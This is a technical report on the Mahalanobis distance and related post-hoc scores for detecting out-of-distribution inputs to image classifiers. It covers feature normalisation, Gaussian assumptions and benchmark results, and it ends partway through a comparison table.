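# Mahalanobis and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection: what they measure and why their decisions are hard to explain

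## Features, logits and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. Its designers usually assume that every later image will belong to one of those classes, but users also submit images that do not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. It should reject the picture, but an ordinary classifier will label it as a dish. Open-set recognition and anomaly detection address nearly the same problem, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that these fields have developed in parallel with little exchange between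 them.

A classifier cannot refuse an input by itself, so a detector adds that option. It computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score is beyond a limit. Two widely used scores are the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the nearest known class, and the energy score, which combines the class outputs into a single number. Neither score comes with a reason, so an operator who gets a flag must work out what in the image the score reflects.

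### From pixels to probabilities

One example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or roughly 150,000 numbers. About fifty layers turn these into 2,048 numbers, called the penultimate features z. Each feature is one learned filter's response averaged over positions in the image, so z contains information about how strongly a pattern occurred but very little about where it occurred.

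The final layer is linear. It multiplies z by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

f = Wz + b

The result is a list of K logits, one per class (here K = 1,000). A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing them by their sum makes the K results add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k.

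This chain has no output for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs that receives an aeroplane. If the logits are 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax gives cat a probability of 95%. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. An image with little evidence for either class can therefore get a high probability for cat if there is even less evidence for dog. Training doesn't prevent this, because the network learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may have some of them.

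A classifier's confidence can even grow as inputs move further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that this is normal for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so a straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a last linear piece. There, the gap between the top logit and the others typically grows in proportion to the distance, which pushes the top probability towards 1. Pixel values have a bounded range, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the data, and the result does not settle what happens with real images. But experiments have also found high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples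 in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave an average top probability of 91% on random Gaussian noise.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, uses a stricter definition, in which the regions that hold nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution must hold almost none of the probability of the ID distribution. Its example of an OOD input is a picture of a car when the ID dataset contains animals.

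The car is a case of semantic shift, in which new classes appear. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. Most benchmark builders think a detector should not flag the blurred dog. *COOkeD* (2025), which describes a detector that combines several classifiers, treats such images as ID on the grounds that a classifier should be able to recognise them. Yang and colleagues agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where it may be better for a model to decline any input that departs from its training data. This report uses OOD for both kinds of shift and specifies which one where it matters.

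Existing detectors respond to changes of style as well as to new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared images of known classes in a changed style with images of new classes at a similar distance from ImageNet, and found that current methods were better at detecting the change of style. They are still not dependable detectors of covariate shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that post-hoc methods perform close to chance when the change of appearance is small, and only moderately well when it is large.

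Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty, as near-OOD (hard to tell from the training data) or far-OOD (easy). For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count the bottles and apples of the related CIFAR-100 collection as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The first version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated the two by type of shift. Near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is much harder to tell which new classes are distant in meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet by how well detectors already did on them, which makes the near-OOD sets harder by construction, so their difficulty is not a finding.

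*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case of near-OOD, using images from ImageNet itself. It starts with 2,597 validation images that an earlier re-annotation had left without a class, and keeps the 655 for which annotators could agree on a specific label outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Since these photographs came from the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, a detector can gain little from differences in style or source.

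### Scoring a network after training

A post-hoc score is computed from an already trained network, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues point out that methods that require retraining can be too expensive to use in production. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, add that leaving the weights alone preserves the classifier's accuracy, and that a post-hoc method needs no prior exposure to OOD data, which by definition nobody has before deployment. The case for post-hoc scores is stronger for larger models. Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, tested DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, by keeping it frozen and training only a linear layer on top. Few people who use a network of that size could retrain it, but anyone who runs it has access to its features and logits.

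The drawback of a post-hoc score is that it depends on features that training shaped for another purpose. To measure how much this matters, Krumpl and colleagues took 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, which differed only in how they had been trained, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each against eight OOD sets. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard model. Beyond that it declined slightly, but the correlation was only −0.08, so it may be safer to say that detection stopped improving. No detector was best under every training recipe. The detectors were also not fully independent of OOD data, because some have settings that Krumpl and colleagues tuned on a validation set containing OOD images.

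Papers use different sign conventions for scores. Krumpl and colleagues use high values to indicate ID inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use them to indicate OOD inputs. Here, a higher value always means a more unusual input, whether the score is the Mahalanobis distance (M), the energy (E) or any other. Results from papers that use the opposite sign have been converted.

### From a score to a decision

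The detector accepts an input x if its score s(x) is at or below a threshold λ, and flags it otherwise. Practitioners usually choose λ using only ID data. They score a held-out set of ID images and set λ so that 95% of the scores fall at or below it, which means the detector will reject about 5% of ID inputs. The share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold is the FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

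In FPR95, ID is the positive class, so an accepted OOD image is a false positive. Zhang and colleagues call OOD the positive class. If that label is taken literally, their FPR95 would be the share of ID images flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, which is a different quantity.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

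Suppose 20 ID images have scores of 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five OOD images score 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 23 and 30. The threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images is 19. It also accepts the OOD images at 12.5 and 18.5, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. The AUROC is the fraction of the 100 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD image has the higher score. The five OOD scores exceed 12, 18, 19, 20 and 20 of the ID scores respectively, which totals 89 pairs and gives an AUROC of 0.89.

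A second detector might give the ID images the same scores but score one OOD image at 0.5 and the other four above 20. Its FPR95 is better, at 20%, but its AUROC is worse, at 0.80, because the OOD image at 0.5 scores below all 20 ID images.

AUROC and FPR95 can also diverge on real data. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of their supervised classifiers, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best result among 21 post-hoc detectors on each OOD set and each measure. On their own 655 photographs, the best AUROC was 0.84 and the best FPR95 was 65%. On an older set, IN1k-OOD, the best AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.83, but the best FPR95 was much better, at 48%. On a set of plant photographs the best FPR95 was 1.2%, which shows how much detection performance depends on the choice of OOD data. A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 can therefore still accept about two thirds of the images it was meant to reject.

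An operator can't tell from either measure how far to trust a flag, because that depends on how often OOD inputs turn up. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the FPR95 is 40%, the detector catches 60 of the OOD inputs but also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Only about one flag in nine is then correct, so a person explaining a flag will usually be explaining why an ordinary image got a high score.

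### The maximum softmax probability

The first baseline for all this was the simplest number available. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest softmax probability and treated a low value as a sign of trouble. With the sign turned round, the score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

The digit classifier separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, even though it gave noise a probability of 91%, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. The 91% was badly wrong as a measure of confidence, but detection needs only the order of the inputs, and the probabilities put most of them in the right order. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, but only 0.85 for the digit classifier tested against letters in various typefaces.

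Li and colleagues still consider the baseline highly competitive with later, more elaborate scores. Its absolute performance is less impressive. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 on far-OOD sets and 0.76 on near-OOD sets. The baseline's formula measures only how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose, so the score does not flag an aeroplane that the classifier confidently labels "cat".

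### What it means to explain a decision

Explaining a detector's decision means stating, in terms a person can check, what about the input put its score above or below the threshold. One way is attribution, which divides an output among the input's pixels or features according to their contribution. This is easy for a single logit, because f_k is a sum of one term per feature plus a constant, so the largest terms can be listed. But the features in that list have only numbers, not names. Another way is to describe the input in concepts. A concept is a direction in feature space that people can recognise and name, such as "striped", and the inner product of an image's features with that direction measures how strongly the image shows it. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, tried this on the energy score with images that a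 classifier had all labelled "dolphin". They could describe two of the directions that best separated the accepted images from the flagged ones as dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea.

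## The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

A detector can skip the softmax and use the penultimate features z directly. If a network places photographs of dogs in one region of feature space and trucks in another, an image that falls far from both regions is probably neither. The features of the training images spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the Mahalanobis distance measures how far away an image is in each direction relative to the spread in that direction.

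### Means, covariance and score

Fitting the detector takes one pass over the training images. The average feature vector of each class c is its class mean:

μ_c = (1/N_c) × (sum of z_i over the N_c training images of class c)

The next step is to subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class. The products of these deviations, averaged over all N training images, form the shared covariance:

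Σ = (1/N) × (sum over all images i of (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of image i)

For ResNet-50, Σ is a grid of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers. The diagonal holds the variance of each feature around its class mean, and the other entries record how strongly pairs of features rise and fall together. A new image x with features z then gets a squared distance to each class, and the smallest of these is its score:

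M_c(x) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

M(x) = min over c of M_c(x)

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives this form, with the opposite sign, as the current standard. It has no settings to tune.

Using a single covariance matrix for all classes is partly a necessity. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, and 1,300 points can't spread in 2,048 independent directions, so a covariance matrix fitted to one class would have no inverse. Pooling the deviations from the class means across all 1,000 classes gives more than a million points. The pooled matrix is an average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. It describes the data well only if classes as different as dogs and trucks scatter around their means in much the same way.

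### The model behind the formula

M follows from a picture in which each class is a Gaussian cloud with its own centre μ_c and the common covariance Σ. The log density of class c at z is

log p(z | c) = −½ M_c(x) − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π

where D is the number of features. Because all classes share Σ, the last two terms are the same for every class and every image. Ranking images by M therefore ranks them by how improbable they are under the class that fits them best.

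Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this score for trained classifiers and gave a reason to expect such clouds. Multiplying out the distance gives

M_c(x) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is proportional to β_c exp(−M_c(x)/2), where β_c is the share of class c among all images. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over classes. The remaining exponent is linear in z, which gives a softmax layer with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and bias −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the features of a network with a softmax layer might therefore be Gaussian.

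Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but so do many other densities, because any factor common to all classes cancels. A softmax classifier therefore doesn't establish that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest M_c is about as accurate as using the network's own softmax. But this test only compares classes with each other, so it also cancels zᵀΣ⁻¹z, the term that grows fastest as z moves far from all the classes. Good classification is thus weak evidence for the part of the model that OOD detection needs most. Müller and Hein examined the features directly and found that several strong networks violate the Gaussian assumption.

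### Wide and narrow directions

The covariance matrix has D perpendicular eigenvectors v_k, each of length 1, and the training features have variance λ_k along v_k. In these coordinates, the matrix inverse becomes a division:

M_c(x) = sum over k of (v_kᵀ(z − μ_c))² / λ_k

The expression v_kᵀ(z − μ_c) is the image's displacement from the class mean along v_k. Ordinary squared distance is the same sum without dividing by λ_k.

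Suppose there are only two directions, a wide one with variance 4 and a narrow one with variance 0.01. A displacement of 2 along the wide direction adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score, while a displacement of 0.5 along the narrow direction adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25. Ordinary squared distance puts them in the opposite order, at 4 and 0.25. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so the first displacement is an unremarkable one standard deviation and the second is five.

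A direction in which the training images barely vary can therefore dominate the score, even if it is unrelated to the classes. For example, if all the training photographs came from one type of camera and one of these directions responds to that camera's noise, a photograph of an ordinary dog taken with a different camera could get a high M.

The more directions there are, the less a single one affects whether an image stands out. If the Gaussian model holds, every term averages 1 for an image from class c, however large or small its λ_k. M_c then averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). For ResNet-50, the average is 2,048 and the standard deviation is 64, so an extra 25 would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. An image stands out only if it has a much larger displacement along one narrow direction (a displacement of 1 adds 100, compared with 25 for 0.5) or moderate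 displacements along many.

Very small variances are also hard to estimate, and a small error in λ_k has a large effect after division. One remedy is shrinkage, which adds a constant to every variance before the inversion. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses this version of the score and notes that shrinkage limits how much weight a narrow direction can get. In the example, adding 0.1 to both variances reduces the narrow direction's contribution from 25 to about 2.3 and the wide direction's only from 1 to 0.98. The choice of constant can therefore change which images a detector flags.

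### The 2018 detector and its tuning

M is simpler than the detector that made the distance popular. Lee and colleagues averaged each layer's responses over positions in the image and computed distances at several depths of the network, with separate means and a separate covariance for each layer. For each layer, they also found the nearest class, changed every pixel's value by a small fixed amount ε in whichever direction reduced the distance to that class, and measured the distance again. Finally, they added up the layers' distances with weights from a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained to separate ID images from OOD ones.

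Their breakdown shows how much each part of the method contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from the SVHN collection as the OOD set. ODIN, an earlier method, perturbs the input and divides the logits by a constant before computing the softmax score.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.97 | 13% |
| Last-layer distance alone | 0.94 | 45% |
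| Distance with input perturbation | 0.98 | 8% |
| Distance at several layers | 0.98 | 9% |
| Distance with both additions | 0.99 | 4% |

The last-layer distance alone beat the softmax baseline but did clearly worse than ODIN, so the record result came from the two additions. With both, the detector outperformed ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set that Lee and colleagues tried. They also used it to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. On one of the harder attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the best earlier method.

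The additions need tuning, however, and this changes what the OOD results mean. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights on a validation set with 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD collection that they then used for testing. The detector for house numbers had thus already learned from labelled house numbers. An AUROC of 0.99 under these conditions measures how well layer distances can separate two known collections. It is an optimistic estimate of performance on inputs that nobody anticipated. (ODIN had the same advantage in this comparison, so the ranking of the two is fairer than the absolute numbers.)

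Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the tuning with adversarial images instead of OOD images. They made these from ID images by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. For a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, performance barely dropped on two of the three OOD sets. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8% to 58%, and the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.84. On LSUN, a collection of scenes, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, about the same as ODIN's. The detector still did better than the softmax baseline, but much of its lead had depended on tuning with OOD images.

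Later work mostly dropped the perturbation and the layer weights. Müller and Hein write that the field has moved to using only the penultimate features, and their formula includes neither addition. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports this change, since the multi-layer version did worse than the last-layer distance on all four ID datasets, for both near-OOD and far-OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.60 with several layers and 0.84 with only the last one. The reason may be that layer weights that suit one kind of OOD image don't suit others.

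Medical images are an exception. In one set of comparisons in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, the multi-layer version averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on near-OOD sets, compared with 0.63 for the last-layer distance. The multi-layer version was almost perfect on five of the seven sets but reached only 0.72 and 0.74 on the other two. It also separated images with covariate shift from ordinary ID images, with an AUROC of 0.99. Early layers respond to texture and colour, so the detector may have been reacting to how the images were produced rather than to what they showed.

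### Subtracting a background

Without its additions, the distance often fails on near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. M had an AUROC of 0.75, below the softmax baseline's 0.80. They then split M into its terms along the eigenvectors. Along the 120 directions with the largest variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from their nearest class mean than the CIFAR-100 images. Along the remaining directions, the two groups were about equally far away on average, but there were so many of these directions that their random variation hid the difference found in the first 120.

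A simulation by Ren and colleagues isolates the effect. It has 1,024 features and two classes, whose means are −1 and +1 in one feature and identical in the other 1,023. Every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD points are at −3 and +3 in the informative feature, eight standard deviations beyond the nearest class, and have the same distribution as ID points in all the others. The informative feature alone is enough to separate the groups without error, yet M achieved an AUROC of only 0.83.

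A shift of eight standard deviations adds 64 to M. The 1,023 uninformative features add about 1,023 to the M of every point, ID or OOD, with a standard deviation of about 45. The difference in this added amount between two randomly chosen points therefore has a standard deviation of about 64, which is as large as the signal. A normal approximation with these values gives an AUROC of roughly 0.83.

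The remedy is to measure how unusual an image is compared with the training data as a whole, and subtract that. Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. Its mean is μ_0 and its covariance is Σ_0. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

M_rel(x) = M(x) − M_0(x), where M_0(x) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

Up to a constant, −½ M_rel is a log-likelihood ratio, the log density of z under the best-fitting class minus its log density under the background. An image gets a low score if its features are much more probable under some class than under the background, and a high score if no class fits them better than the background does.

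The subtraction removes the uninformative directions because Σ_0 equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means around μ_0. If the class means do not differ along an eigenvector v_k of Σ, the variance along v_k is λ_k in both matrices and the centre is the same in both models, so the terms for v_k in M and M_0 cancel. In the simulation, this eliminates the noise from all 1,023 uninformative features. An OOD point at 3 still has a difference of 64 − 9/1.06, or about 56, while ID points stay close to zero, and the AUROC rises to 1.

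The same cancellation can also remove evidence that an image is out of distribution. In the earlier example with a wide and a narrow direction, suppose the class means differ only along the wide one, with a variance of 12 around the overall mean. The background variances are then 16 and 0.01. An image is 2 from its class mean and 6 from the overall mean along the wide direction, and 0.5 from both along the narrow one. It has M = 1 + 25 = 26 and M_0 = 36/16 + 25 = 27.25, so M_rel is −1.25. The displacement of five standard deviations along the narrow direction adds 25 to both distances, so it has no effect on M_rel. This is an improvement if the displacement was irrelevant variation, but not if it was the only sign that something was wrong.

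The relative distance usually outperformed M on near-OOD benchmarks. In the CIFAR-100 test, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the gain was small, from 0.88 to 0.90. Ren and colleagues also tested a classifier of bacterial DNA sequences on sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, where the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.69. M had become worse as that classifier trained. Its AUROC fell from 0.66 after 50,000 steps to 0.53 after 500,000, even though the classifier's accuracy on new sequences rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy.

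How much the relative distance helps depends on the features. Ren and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. When the network had only general pretraining and had not yet learned the CIFAR-100 classes, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80. After they trained it on CIFAR-100, M alone reached 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. They suspect that this further training removes most features irrelevant to the classes, so the subtraction has little left to correct.

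*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three networks with ImageNet as the ID set. Two of them, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are transformers. The values are AUROCs.

| Network | Near-OOD, M | Near-OOD, M_rel | Far-OOD, M | Far-OOD, M_rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Swin-T | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

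On ResNet-50, M is barely better than chance for near-OOD images, and the subtraction improves it to about the level of the softmax baseline. The subtraction makes little difference on the two transformers. Even the best near-OOD result here, 0.80 on ViT-B/16, has an FPR95 of 66%.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) corrects the weighting of directions by adjusting the covariance matrix instead of by subtraction. With a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of M over four near-OOD comparisons from 0.69 to 0.80, and it also improved the relative distance. Since adjusting the covariance helped, the plain distance probably does poorly on near-OOD images largely because of how it weights directions.

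### Where the signal lies

In 2020, Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed instead that M works so well because it picks up information that is useless for classification. They showed that M_0, the score without class information that Ren and colleagues later subtracted, did as well as M in most of their tests. If this is right in general, the relative distance removes the part of the score that makes it effective.

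Ren and colleagues tested the idea on near-OOD images, and there it failed. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, M_0 had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance and far below the 0.75 of M. With the two datasets exchanged, it reached 0.84, against 0.88 for M. They also tried a partial distance, another proposal of Kamoi and Kobayashi, which adds up the terms for only some of the eigenvectors. For CIFAR-100, the best choice was the 76 directions with the largest variance, which gave 0.80. Leaving out the widest directions and keeping the narrow ones made detection worse. (The figure of 0.80 flatters the partial distance a little, because finding the number 76 took a search on the test images.)

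These results don't refute the original account for far-OOD images. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that M_0 performs well when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives house numbers, and both findings may be right. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in many ways that have nothing to do with telling a cat from a dog, whereas the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 resemble the images in CIFAR-100 in everything except their class. The OpenMIBOOD comparison fits this reading. The relative distance scored 0.61 on far-OOD images and 0.52 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.91 and 0.63 for M. Subtracting the background seems to have removed most of what distinguished the unfamiliar medical images.

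Which directions are most useful also depends on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) measured the contribution of each eigenvector in a range of models. Some models came close to their best FPR95 with a few wide directions, while others needed almost the whole spectrum. A vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k got its best result mainly from narrow directions, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues had found with CIFAR-100. Even large differences between ID and OOD images along many directions did not guarantee a low FPR95.

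*MaRS* (2026) also found more signal in low-variance directions, although it measured residuals, the part of a representation that a fitted model leaves unexplained, rather than the features themselves. Relative to the ID variance, OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much along the low-variance directions as along the high-variance ones. Dividing by the variance helps in such cases because it gives the most weight to the directions with the clearest differences.

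But a direction in which the training features vary little is useful only if unfamiliar images differ along it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that they may not when a network is trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical scan. Training can then compress the features into the few directions that separate the known classes, so that neither ID nor OOD images vary much along the others. Dividing by a tiny variance could magnify the small differences that remain, but shrinkage limits this effect. The distance then fails to detect unfamiliar images because training has removed most of the information that would distinguish them.

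## Whether features form Gaussian clusters

One can compute M for any set of features, but it ranks images by how improbable they are only if the Gaussian model fits. The model's assumptions are that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance Σ. Either could hold without the other, since classes could be Gaussian with different covariances, or share a covariance without being Gaussian.

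Müller and Hein tested both claims because M gave such uneven results on networks of similar quality. For example, they tested SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 87.1% accuracy, on NINCO, a collection of photographs of new classes. NINCO's makers had removed images containing ImageNet objects. M had an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2-B, but only 31.3% on ViT-B-augreg, a vision transformer trained with data augmentation and regularisation that has a lower accuracy of 84.5%.

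### Testing for Gaussian classes

If a class is Gaussian, the lengths of its feature vectors should be nearly constant. The squared length of a vector z from class c has the average

tr(Σ) + ‖μ_c‖²

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances λ_k. Its variance is the sum over k of 2λ_k² + 4m_k²λ_k, where m_k is the component of the class mean along the eigenvector v_k. With 1,024 features of variance 1 and a class mean of zero, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. The length itself, or feature norm, is then about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so almost every vector has a norm between 30 and 34.

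Real features have unequal variances, which makes the norm less constant than in this example. Müller and Hein allowed for this by drawing random vectors from Gaussians with the class means and covariance of SwinV2-B's features. The norms of these vectors varied little. Those of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes, and their distribution had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in the simulation. By contrast, the feature norms of ViT-B-augreg behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

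A quantile plot checks the same assumption along one direction at a time. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training vector, took its component along a direction, and divided by the standard deviation. They sorted the results and plotted them against the values expected from a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would fall on a straight diagonal line. SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, departed strongly from the diagonal at the ends, which again indicates heavy tails. Of the networks they plotted, only ViT-B-augreg stayed close to the diagonal.

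### Testing for a shared covariance

If all classes share one covariance, the variance of each class along any direction should equal the pooled variance along it. To measure the disagreement, Müller and Hein first rescaled the features so that the pooled variance was 1 in every direction. For each class they took the difference between its own variance and 1, squared it, and averaged over all directions. In symbols, this is the average of

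(uᵀA_c u)², where A_c = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

over all vectors u of length 1, where Σ_c is the covariance of class c alone. The final score is the average over the classes.

SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and ViT-B-augreg 0.05. These scores are squared deviations, so taking square roots, a typical class variance differs from the pooled variance by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in ViT-B-augreg. With 1,300 images per class and Gaussian features, sampling error would contribute only about 2/1,300, or 0.0015, to each score. Even ViT-B-augreg, the network that fits the model best, therefore has classes with clearly different covariances.

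ImageNet has too few images in each class to estimate a separate covariance matrix per class. Müller and Hein note that more flexible Gaussian mixtures have not yet worked as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet.

### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

The variation in feature norm matters because M depends on the norm. In SwinV2-B, M was low for images with small feature norms and high for those with large ones, whether the images were ID or OOD. An OOD image with a small feature norm could therefore be mistaken for ID.

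This seems odd if we picture each class as a tight cluster around its mean, since a very short vector should be far from all the clusters. The explanation is that ordinary images are also far from their class means when M adds up the displacements along every direction. Their average distance is D, the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. A feature vector of zero has the score

M(0) = min over c of μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

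If the nearest class mean is 20 standard deviations from zero, the zero vector has an M of 400, less than half the average for training images. It is far from the mean along one direction but has none of the small deviations that an ordinary image has along the other 1,023. Under the Gaussian model, such a low score is also anomalous, since it is about 14 standard deviations below the average. But the detector flags only high scores, so it accepts the vector.

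Müller and Hein showed that this happens in practice by multiplying the features of NINCO's OOD images by a constant and leaving the ID features alone. When they doubled the OOD features, SwinV2-B's FPR95 fell to zero. When they scaled them by half or less, the detector accepted every OOD image, even at a factor of zero, where every image had the same all-zero feature vector. Scaling by a positive factor doesn't change a vector's direction, so changing the norm alone was enough to reverse the detector's decisions.

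Plain-colour images have short feature vectors because they contain hardly any of the edges and textures that activate a network's filters, so many of their features are small. The detector can therefore score a completely black image, which attribution methods often use as a neutral reference, as more in-distribution than a photograph of a dog. This explains the earlier finding that M did well on some difficult photographs but failed on synthetic images that should have been easy.

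Earlier work had reported that OOD images tend to have smaller feature norms than ID images. Müller and Hein found that noise and other synthetic images tended to fit this pattern, but natural OOD photographs, such as those in NINCO, often had larger norms than ID images, so a detector can't just flag short feature vectors.

### Scaling every vector to length one

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide each feature vector by its norm:

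ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The method scales the training images' feature vectors to length 1 before computing the class means and covariance, and does the same for each new image before computing M. Only the vector's direction then affects the score. Vectors that all have length 1 can't be exactly Gaussian, but this matters little with many features, because Gaussian vectors would have nearly the same length anyway.

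The change lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, matching ViT-B-augreg's result with the plain Mahalanobis score. The relative distance improved less, from an average of 41.8% to 38.9%.

The gains were even clearer on synthetic images. Müller and Hein ran tests on 17 sets of noise and other simple patterns, and counted a test as failed if the FPR95 was 10% or more. SwinV2-B failed 10 tests with plain features and none with unit-length features. The same change cut failures from five to none for a ConvNeXtV2 network, and from 14 to none for a transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

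Scaling the features to unit length also made them fit the model better. The quantile plots moved closer to the diagonal, and the variance deviation of SwinV2-B fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The ID images that the detector wrongly flags at the usual threshold came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with plain features and from 728 with unit-length features. If the shared covariance suited every class equally, these errors would be spread evenly and would come from more than 900 classes. They wouldn't come from all 1,000, because a class with 50 test images and a 5% error rate has about an 8% chance of having none flagged. Some classes therefore still have too many false alarms, even with unit-length features.

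The table compares seven of the networks. Deviation is the variance score described above, and the FPR95 values are averages over the five OOD sets.

| Network | Deviation, plain | Deviation, unit length | FPR95, plain | FPR95, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
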